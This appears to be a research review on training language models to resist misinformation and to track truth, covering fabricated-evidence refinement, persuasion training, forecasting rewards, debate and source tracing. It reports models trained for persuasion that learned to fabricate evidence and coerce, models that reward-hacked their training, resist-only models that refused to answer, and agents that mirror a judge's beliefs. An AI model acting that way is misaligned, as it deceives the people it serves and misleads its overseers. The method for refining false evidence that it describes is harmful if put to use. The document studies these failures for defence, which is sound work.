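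The revisions also added false credentials. Fewer than 1% of the first drafts named a well-known outlet such as the BBC or Reuters, compared with 27% after three rounds of revision. A model with a search tool could check whether Reuters ever published the story, but the models in this test saw only the text. Two misinformation experts, asked not to search, judged 89.5% of a sample of the evidence at least moderately credible. The models' mistakes are therefore understandable, and training them to examine the wording more closely might not help much.

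Wan and colleagues proposed Deceptive Intent Shielding, which warns the model instead of training it further. An analyst model reads the evidence first and adds a note about the likely deceptive intent behind it. These notes lowered average belief by between 8% and 41%, depending on the models. For hard claims, GPT-5's rating fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 was the analyst, but only to 3.51 when Qwen2.5 72B was. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may explain its success, and a developer usually won't know which model an adversary used. Even with the best notes, GPT-5's rating stayed well above its original 1.94.

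The main results cover only false claims, so, like the chatbot audits, they can't show whether the notes produce better judgement or blanket scepticism. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. They use this to argue that intent is detectable, but honest evidence also supports claims, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell the two apart.

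### Teaching a model when to change its mind

Persuasive dialogues can include good arguments as well as bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions with known answers. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, such as a stubborn one and a receptive one, and the discussion continued separately from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the discussions that branched from it. The paper then trained models on pairs of these replies to prefer the higher-scoring one.

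They compared three versions of this training, which used examples of resisting bad persuasion, examples of accepting good persuasion, or an equal mix of the two. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The misinformation column comes from a separate test in which an adversary argues for false answers.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right after bad persuasion | Right after good persuasion | Right overall |
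|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The resist-only model adopted the fewest false answers on the misinformation test, so a developer who looked only at that test would choose it. But it accepted hardly any corrections, and in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. The balanced model did best on everything except the misinformation test. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy stayed at about 73%, while the untrained model's fell from 73% to 40%.

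Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for what made a balanced Llama 3.1 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted 96% of its decisions. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it already found more plausible, which works well for trivia. But a model that had absorbed propaganda in pretraining would use the same rule to reject accurate corrections.

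*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about professional knowledge and about safety. The table shows how often three rounds of persuasion corrected a wrong answer or overturned a right one.

| Training | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
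| Resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions the model still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers. It had initially answered only 37% of those questions correctly, so some of its right answers were probably guesses. A model that doesn't know a subject has little basis for telling a good argument from a bad one, and practice at arguing can't supply that knowledge. Such a model would do better to consider who is speaking, but neither experiment trained this.

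The benefit also depends on the model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained several models on examples of misleading persuasion. Afterwards GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. Huang and colleagues measured only resistance to false arguments, so GPT-4o-mini's high score could partly reflect the stubbornness that resist-only training produced elsewhere.

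### What blanket scepticism costs

Blanket scepticism does the most damage when nearly all claims are true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model reads 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. After training, it accepts 20% of the false claims instead of 60%, but it also accepts only 80% of the true claims instead of 95%.

| | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
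| Before training | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 105 |
| After training | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 200 |

The model makes 40 fewer errors on false claims and 135 more on true ones, so its total nearly doubles. Whether the training pays depends on the share of claims that are false, f. It prevents 0.40 errors for each false claim and causes 0.15 for each true one, so it reduces errors only if

0.40f > 0.15(1 − f), or f > 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27.

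The training increases the model's total errors if fewer than about 27% of the claims are false. Researchers often test with equal numbers of true and false claims, which can hide this problem. On a test with 500 of each, the same training would cut the errors from 325 to 200 and look like a clear success. A developer therefore needs to weight the two error rates by the proportions of true and false claims the model will see in use.

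Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If 10% of claims are false, the training is worthwhile when accepting a falsehood does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a truth (135 / 40). That could easily be true for a fake cure, but it's less clear for a flood warning, because ignoring a real one can kill people.

The share of false claims also varies by source, so the sceptical model would do better on a site where half the stories are invented and worse on a careful newspaper. A model that could tell the two apart could treat the site's claims with more suspicion than the newspaper's.

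### Techniques missing from the training

Resistance to one kind of manipulation may not carry over to another. In *Battling Misinformation*, Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025) asked eight small open models questions with a false premise, and changed only how confidently the user stated it. Phi 3 failed to correct the premise 53% of the time when the user introduced it with "As we know", 92% with "I think" and 94% with "I guess". Llama 3.1's failure rate also rose, from 5% to 8% and then 10%. The other six models did better when the user sounded less sure.

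Some of the "false" premises were debatable. One that fooled every model placed the Sistine Chapel in Rome, when it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds. But the premises were the same in each version, so they can't explain why a more hesitant phrase nearly doubled Phi 3's failures. These models had no special training against manipulation, but a developer who trained a model only on confident lies could easily miss a weakness like Phi 3's.

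A list of techniques can also miss the simplest attack, which is to repeat a wrong answer without any argument. Tan and colleagues found that repetition alone overturned 76% of right answers in the small open models they tested. None of the six techniques they tried, such as citing experts or appealing to emotion, did better. Arguments helped more against the stronger GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, where repetition overturned 32% of right answers and evidence-based persuasion overturned 41%.

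Training a generator and a detector against each other is meant to keep exposing the detector to tricks it hasn't learned. In MisBelief, a refiner improves the fake evidence in response to a reviewer's criticism, but the reviewer is never trained to catch the improved version. A full version of the design would also train the detector on each new batch of fakes, along with equally polished true evidence so that it didn't learn to reject everything persuasive. Even then, the detector would be trained only on the tricks its own generator found.

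### What happens to a model trained to persuade

A generator rewarded for convincing a detector may learn to deceive more generally. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) studied this kind of reward using historical trials at the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in the juror's belief.

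With a juror who started at 10%, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the probability by 49 points before training and by 86 afterwards. Much of the gain came with dishonesty. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the model to lie. The dishonesty carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the training hadn't included.

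When Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor models to recognise fabricated evidence, the models became almost perfect at it but still fabricated evidence themselves. They used distortion and coercion about as often as models trained without this skill. Directly penalising distortion and coercion cut their use by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness also improved much less.

Learning to spot fabrications didn't make the models fabricate more, which is partly reassuring for anyone who wants to train detectors. But the result also means that a model that detects lies well can't be assumed to be honest. The prosecutors became worse at recognising fabrications, including their own, as they trained for persuasion alone. A developer would therefore be wise to keep the generator and the detector as separate models and release only the detector.

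The form of the training text also matters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training on persuasive arguments made a model's writing better at changing attitudes, by about 0.3 standard deviations, even for a model first trained on conspiracy material. A model trained to predict propaganda word by word may also learn the false claims, as Mayne's models did despite explicit warnings. Persuasion-balanced training reduces this risk by putting the misleading argument in the prompt and training the model on its reply.

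### Persuasion that works in both directions

Understanding persuasion helps people spread false beliefs as well as correct them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) compares the two uses in four experiments with 3,996 American participants. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie in every experiment except the one on accuracy.

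| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most models had no consistent advantage when arguing for the truth. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, and participants rated its arguments more highly when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. Debunking, however, produced more of the very large changes in belief. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

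The instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the model's promotion of conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds without significantly weakening its debunking. Clearly false statements fell from 23% to 6% of the claims it made in favour of a theory. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often began arguing against the theory as it listed the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as without the instruction.

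The remaining effect shows that a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Fact-checking each sentence would miss this, so a truth-seeking reader also has to ask what evidence is missing. A detector trained only on fabrications would get no practice at spotting omissions.

Developers can also build the accuracy constraint into a model. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. But this doesn't protect people from a propagandist who chooses a more compliant model or removes a model's safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

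Publishing the training material also carries a risk. Naming propaganda techniques gives adversaries little they don't have, since scholars were publishing lists of them in the 1930s. A working method for refining false evidence is more useful to them. In MisBelief, a single round of revision raised GPT-5's belief in hard claims from 1.72 to 3.57. Wan and colleagues plan to control access to their data and restrict it to research. That may slow a casual imitator, but a capable adversary can build a similar revision process from ordinary models, so models will still need to withstand refined false evidence.

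## Choosing a reward that tracks truth

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues were able to teach a model when to change its answer because trivia questions have known answers. To teach the same skill in news, politics or history, a developer has to find a reward for questions without known answers. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at earning its reward, so wherever the reward differs from the truth, the model learns to follow the reward. There are six main candidates for this reward.

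| Signal | What it measures | Where it is available | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | A match with a known answer | Mathematics, code, exams | Rewards overconfidence and shortcuts |
| Resolved forecasts | The probability given to what later happened | Elections, prices, appointments | Outcomes arrive late, leak early or never come |
| Expert or fact-checker labels | Agreement with specialists | Claims that someone has checked | Specialists share errors, and adversaries can fool them |
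| Agreement across opposed raters | Approval from people who usually disagree | Widely read social media posts | Both camps can be wrong, and fake accounts can pose as both |
| Judged debate | Which side convinced the judge | Any question with two sides | The better debater wins |
| Internal consistency | Whether a model's beliefs fit together | Any question | A consistent set of falsehoods scores well |

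### Checkable answers

When the reward depends on a program checking a proof or running code, an adversary would have to tamper with the program or the answer key to corrupt it. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer gets the same reward whether the model states it with 51% or 99% confidence, which is why *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

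*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is a version of the Brier score where higher is better. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, the model's average score fell below zero, which is worse than it would have scored by giving every answer a probability of zero.

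When the Brier-style score was the only reward, the trained model answered "Unknown" with no confidence on about 40% of questions. Guessing earned it little more. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, reporting p honestly earns p² on average, so a guess with a 10% chance earns 0.01, while "Unknown" earns zero. Adding one point for a right answer raises the value of that guess to 0.11, and the best probability to report is still 10%. With this combined reward, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% and accuracy rose, while the Brier-style score stayed as good.

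Models also learn to earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained only by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct predictions and proper formatting, consistently hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. In response, the researchers trained the model on examples of complete reasoning before reinforcement learning.

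### Training on resolved forecasts

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the model gives a probability, but later events reveal it. This makes forecasting questions the best available source of ground truth in politics and economics, where a model has to weigh partial and self-interested reports.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The model read headlines from before the forecast date and earned a higher reward for a lower Brier score. With 100,000 machine-written questions added to its training and seven predictions combined for each test question, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

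A flaw in the training method can undo the benefit of a good reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average. The standard version also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both.

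Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that dividing by the spread can shift the probability a model learns to report. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster around 0.9 for events that happen 90% of the time. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.88 and 0.92 differ by only 0.008 in Brier score. If it doesn't, they differ by 0.072, which is nine times as much. This larger penalty balances the lower frequency of non-events, which are one-ninth as common as events. Dividing by the spread removes the difference in penalties, so training pushes the model towards about 0.99.

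Ye and colleagues left out the division and trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search a news archive before forecasting. They used 1,028 resolved events and asked for forecasts on several dates before each outcome. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, while giving every option equal probability scored 0.771. These scores aren't comparable with Turtel's because the questions have several options and the scale runs from 0 to 2. With one forecast date per event, training improved the score only to 0.668. The best version was still less accurate than the crowd's forecasts.

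A further experiment separated finding evidence from judging it. Several models made forecasts using articles that GLM-4.5-Air had collected before or after its training, and they scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles collected after. When the trained and untrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. But it also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of that gain may have come from better-calibrated guessing rather than better reading. The experiment didn't vary how reliable the articles were, so it can't show whether the model learned to judge sources.

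Calibration seems to carry over to other subjects. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting model, OpenForecaster, was also better calibrated on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic on Thinking Machines' site, describes a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, trained on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. Training added only 3 points when the model had no prepared research to read.

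### Forecasts by models and by people

The best AI forecasting systems now perform about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points.

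These results don't show that training on outcomes made the difference. The institute describes its top system, from Cassi AI, as a pipeline that searches for information and combines several models' forecasts. But Mantic's trained model supplied two of the five forecasts in the best mixture the company found.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July comparison. The company, which sells human forecasts, points out that the superforecasters made theirs in July 2024, mostly working alone, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entries did significantly worse than the prices they had been shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating them. Copying a good crowd estimate is sensible forecasting, but rewarding it gives a model little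 practice at weighing testimony and lets anyone who can move the price influence the model's forecasts.

### Late, leaked and missing outcomes

A question about an election two years away takes two years to produce a reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions as they resolve. Accuracy generally improved over eight days, but this method suits only questions that resolve quickly. Most developers instead use questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends. These questions become less useful as newer models learn about those events in pretraining.

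Answers can also leak into the evidence or the questions. Publishers update old articles, so a search engine's date filter may return a page that already contains the outcome. Chandak and colleagues used a fixed archive and excluded articles from the month before each outcome. They also had a language model write questions from 248,000 news articles, and more than 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer. Training without removing these leaks made the forecasting model worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers claiming that models beat superforecasters on already resolved questions.

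Using only resolved questions introduces another bias. By the end of 2026, the question "Will the minister resign before 2030?" can only have resolved as yes, because it can't resolve as no until 2030. A collection of resolved questions therefore contains too many yeses. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by including only questions whose original closing date had passed.

A single outcome is also a noisy measure of reasoning quality. When an event with a 10% chance happens, training rewards any argument that led the model to predict it, however bad. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that models may learn to rationalise outcomes this way. Training on many questions averages out the noise in the probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is sound.

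The reward also depends on someone reporting the outcome. Chandak and colleagues took each answer from a single news article. This is safe for the name of a new prime minister but not for who broke a ceasefire, because whoever controls the report then controls the reward. A developer could instead ask whether an official inquiry will blame the army. That question will get a clear answer, but the model would learn to predict the inquiry's finding, not what the army did.

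### Experts and opposed raters

Experts can label claims that no future event will settle, but fact-checkers have time for only a small share of them. Experts also disagree with each other. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, two committees independently judged the same papers, and their decisions had a correlation of 0.58. An adversary can also influence the labels by deceiving the experts, as MisBelief's fabricated evidence did, or by pressuring them.

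Models can learn such labels without learning to recognise truth, as RoBERTa apparently did when Leite and colleagues trained it to classify text. A chatbot rewarded for its answers would have more room than a classifier to learn the labellers' preferences in style and politics.

Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, tries to reduce this problem by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. After at least five ratings, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a program scores the note using matrix factorisation. In simplified form, it explains each rating as

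rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and a note's status depends on its helpfulness, not on the part of its ratings that its slant explains. Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 lean the other. Everyone in the larger camp approves of note A and nobody in the smaller camp does, while 80% of each camp approves of note B. Note A has the higher simple average, 0.9 to 0.8, but note B wins by 0.8 to 0.5 if the two camps count equally, as they roughly do in the factorisation.

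*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using this as a training reward. One model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and another would learn to write notes that all of them rate highly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that uses community input both in training and in operation. It produces 52% of the notes that raters judge helpful enough to show widely. This is a large practical success, but the figure measures approval, and a note can please both camps without being accurate.

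Both camps can also share a false belief. In 1543, most Catholics and most Protestants would have rejected a note saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. One camp may also reject an accurate note because it embarrasses them. An adversary can run some accounts that vote with one camp and some that vote with the other for months, then have them all approve the same false note. The program would give their agreement more weight than agreement among accounts that had always voted alike.

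### Judged debate

In a judged debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a less informed judge decides who is right. The opponent is meant to expose lies that the judge would have missed. Debate could provide a reward for almost any disputed question, but the reward measures persuasion. Wei and colleagues rewarded prosecutor models for changing a juror's belief, and the models learned to fabricate evidence. These models faced no opponent, so the experiment shows the danger of rewarding persuasion, but it doesn't test whether debate would have contained that danger. Even a skilled opponent can't expose a fabrication if neither side can check it.

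Debate has shown some promise as a way to grade answers. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared about a dozen designs for a model that grades answers to hard conceptual questions. The best design used debate, and its grades had a correlation of 0.595 with human grades after calibration on three examples. The researchers don't know whether that agreement would hold if they trained another model to earn high grades from this grader.

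### Internal consistency and the martingale test

A developer can test whether a model's beliefs fit together without knowing which are true. One such test uses the rule that a rational reasoner can't predict which way it will next change its mind, which statisticians call the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure violations by fitting a line to many questions:

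change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + noise.

If the Martingale Score, M, is positive, the model tends to become surer of whatever it already thought likely. The invented example below compares two models that start with the same beliefs.

| Belief before reasoning | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
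| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Model A's beliefs change by −0.10, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.10. The fitted line has a slope of 0.35, so each extra 10 points of starting belief predicts a change 3.5 points higher. Model B's beliefs change more overall, by +0.10, −0.10, −0.10 and +0.10, but the slope is zero because its starting beliefs don't predict the direction of the change.

He et al. had GPT-4o estimate the beliefs that six models expressed as they reasoned. The questions covered forecasting, decisions about research papers, and value-laden topics from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView, which has no answer key that would reveal the bias. Asking models to think critically made almost no difference overall. Debate didn't reliably help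 either, since the scores for decisions about papers were positive in all 18 combinations.

On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. This supports using the test to find bad reasoning, but He and colleagues left training on it to future work. A model that never changes its mind would pass the test, and so would one that raised every belief by 10 points, because a constant change has a slope of zero.

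Another test, mutual predictability, measures how well a separate model can predict one of the tested model's answers from its answers to other questions. If someone says a bridge collapsed on Monday, they should also say it was closed to traffic on Tuesday. But consistency is weak evidence of truth when all the beliefs come from one source. LatGPT's church texts would make its errors about astronomy fit together very well, and a propaganda office can write stories that support each other.

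### The TruthSeekingGym study

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* used these tests in a larger experiment. The researchers tried to measure each of the seven failures they exclude from truth-seeking.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Grades from the debate-based judge |
| Caring too much about acceptability | Grades from the debate-based judge |
| Parroting common wisdom | Grades from the debate-based judge |
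| Confirmation bias | The martingale test |
| Sycophancy that affects reasoning | Whether reasoning gets worse when the user supports a false answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability |
| Claims too vague to refute | Whether an answer helps another model predict web search results |

The measure for vague claims failed. Different predictor models gave conflicting results about which answers were useful, and those results did not correlate with LMArena ratings, which rank chatbots by users' votes. The researchers suspect that answers changed the predicted probabilities of particular words for reasons unrelated to the facts. For example, an answer could look informative just because it shares vocabulary with a web page.

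Mutual predictability, by contrast, correlated strongly with LMArena ratings, and length and style didn't explain the correlation. Those ratings measure what users prefer, so the correlation is only indirect evidence about truth. The measure worked best with base models as predictors, and larger base models did better. Among instruction-tuned predictors, larger ones did worse, perhaps because they had learned more about style.

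To improve consistency without labels, the researchers had a model answer a set of questions, then repeatedly rewrite each answer while looking at the others. This reduced excessive concern for acceptability. They also tried two training rewards:

- **Covering considerations.** The researchers listed the considerations in a human-written text and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If the text contained five and the model mentioned four, the reward was 0.8. The model lost nothing for adding its own ideas or reaching a different conclusion, so a text with poor judgement could still be useful.
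- **The Brier score.** The researchers rewarded forecasts on resolved questions. This improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and beat training the model to imitate examples.

Rewarding the model for covering considerations greatly improved its results on new subjects and on other measures, mainly because it learned to use much longer reasoning. It also began to state probabilities, though the training didn't require this. But the researchers thought it had become better at finding considerations without clearly becoming better at judging them. A model could also score well by mentioning every planted argument in a text without questioning any of them.

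The researchers trained a model first on coverage, to teach it to find considerations, and then on the Brier score, to teach it to weigh them. The combination worked poorly, and they recommend choosing one method according to the model's intended use.

Improvement on one measure seldom carried over to another. Training on one measure failed to improve another or made it worse about half the time. Only two pairs showed significant transfer. Training for consistency reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. Training on other measures never improved forecasting accuracy. Across different prompts, accuracy at forecasting was also uncorrelated with accuracy at judging research papers, so a developer can't assume that a good forecaster will be good at settling other disputes.

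*Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* presents its study as groundwork rather than conclusive evidence. The software is still an early version, but the paper describes a modular design for adding new subjects, measures and training methods.

### Rewarding what the judge believes

Labels, ratings and debate verdicts all depend on what a judge believes. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 questions and is wrong about 10 of them. A model that always gives the true answer earns 90% of the available reward, while one that always gives the answer the judge believes earns 100%. Training will therefore favour the second model, even if the judge is trying to reward truth.

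This happens only if the model can learn when the judge will be wrong. The table compares three kinds of judge.

| The judge's mistakes in training | Reward for the true answer | Reward for predicting the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, in a pattern the model can learn | 90% | 100% |
| 10%, at random | 90% | 90% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If a tired judge sometimes presses the wrong button, the errors are random and the model's best prediction is still the true answer. A judge who always believes the defence ministry makes systematic errors, which the model can learn. An adversary's successful lies are likely to cause systematic errors too, because the same tactic tends to fool the same judge repeatedly. More labels from that judge would only make the pattern easier to learn.

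*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes this argument mathematically. Latent knowledge here means what a model knows about things its developers can't observe. The paper considers "robustly capable" agents, which earn as much reward as possible however conditions change. It proves that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent will be an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the judge would believe.

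Even a judge who makes no mistakes in training doesn't guarantee honesty, because an honest agent and a simulator of the judge earn the same reward. Suppose an engineer correctly labels simple programs as working or faulty, and both agents later see a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent reports the fault, while the simulator says the program works, as the engineer would.

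The main theorem generalises this example. If the judge would be wrong somewhere outside the training conditions, and the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well, training may produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

The proofs simplify by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables, that every question asks for the value of one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. Real models don't perform perfectly under every change of conditions, so one might learn only some of a judge's mistakes, or none. But the ambiguity in the engineer example doesn't depend on perfect performance, and relaxing the other assumptions would mostly make honesty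 harder to define.

Despite the theorem, a training method could favour honest agents by using evidence other than their answers, such as a model's internal activity. Scientist AI's preference for short explanations might also favour honesty, if reporting the facts takes a shorter description than imitating a judge. According to the paper, its results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, so developers would have to show that this preference selects the honest predictor.

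Developers can also make more of the world observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Satellite images or a later court disclosure can let a judge check a claim that once rested on testimony. The paper proves that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones, so accurate feedback encourages honesty wherever a judge can give it.

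A developer could use resolved forecasts to look for simulators. Judges would predict the outcomes of events, and a model would be trained on their verdicts alone. Once the outcomes are known, the developer can check whether the model followed the judges on the questions they got wrong or did better. The test needs many such questions, since even an honest model will sometimes make the same mistake from the same evidence. It also can't cover disputes that never resolve, where a simulator would be hardest to detect.

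## Checking claims against evidence while answering

No reward can teach a model this morning's news, so a model has to find and weigh evidence while it answers. A system built for this would work through seven steps:

1. Split the draft answer into separate claims, each of which can be true or false by itself.
2. Search for pages that bear on each claim, including pages that might contradict it.
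3. Trace each page's report back to whoever first made it.
4. Merge the pages that share an origin, so that copies count once.
5. Weigh the remaining origins, along with any measurements or other direct evidence.
6. State a probability, or decline to answer if the evidence is too weak.
7. Cite the origins as well as the pages that repeated them.

### Eight pages with two origins

In a made-up example, someone asks after days of heavy rain whether the Velna dam has burst. The system finds eight pages reporting that it burst at dawn.

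| Pages | What the system finds | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A post on an anonymous messaging channel | The channel |
| 2, 3 | Articles that link to the post | The channel |
| 4, 5, 6 | Articles with no stated source, which misspell the dam's name just as the post did | Probably the channel |
| 7 | A news agency's interview with a duty officer at the regional emergency service | The duty officer |
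| 8 | A newspaper's reprint of the interview | The duty officer |

Pages 4, 5 and 6 are the hardest to trace. Historians use shared mistakes like this misspelling to detect copying. Publication times also help, since a page that appeared before the post can't have copied it.

Given the rain, the model starts with a probability of 0.2 that the story is true. The probability that the channel would post the story is 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability that the agency would quote an officer confirming it is 0.5 if it is true and 0.05 if false, a ratio of 10.

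| How the system counts the pages | Combined ratio | Probability that the dam burst |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent pages | 3⁶ × 10² = 72,900 | 0.99995 |
| Two independent origins | 3 × 10 = 30 | 0.88 |
| One origin, because the officer was relying on the post | 3 | 0.43 |

The last row shows why the system can't stop tracing at the agency. If the officer had only read the channel's post, the interview adds no evidence. The system can check whether the officer described anything that wasn't in the post, but it will often have to guess.

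Whether the system should answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give a flat yes or no only when p − 3(1 − p) is positive, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This requires p to be above 75%. If the probability that the dam has burst is 0.88, the system can answer yes. At 0.43, it should give neither answer, but it should still mention the post and the 43% chance that the dam has burst, because someone who lives below the dam would want to know.

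The system should also report how much evidence a probability is based on. A probability of 0.43 based on one anonymous post could change completely with the next report, while the same probability based on a dozen strong reports on each side probably won't.

### Evidence outside testimony

Most checks only lead to another document. The system can check the newspaper against the agency and the agency against the officer, but the officer's account is still testimony. Four kinds of evidence are not testimony: measurements, computations, records with a secure history, and later events.

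Suppose a river gauge just below the dam shows no rise in the water. This reading has a probability of 0.02 if the dam burst, since the gauge might be stuck, and 0.95 if it didn't. The odds that the dam burst fall from 7.5 to 0.16, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.14, so this one reading outweighs all eight pages. Like the seismometer reading at the Orlo bridge, the gauge reading deserves this much weight only if nobody could have altered it, for example because several organisations receive the data automatically.

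Computations are the easiest of the four for a model to carry out itself. For example, a short program could show that the impossible interval in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats would require data on more than 10 million customers. Models often skip checks they can perform, so the system should run computations automatically.

Later events will settle whether the dam burst, but too late for the first answer. They can improve later answers only if reports of them reach the system. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

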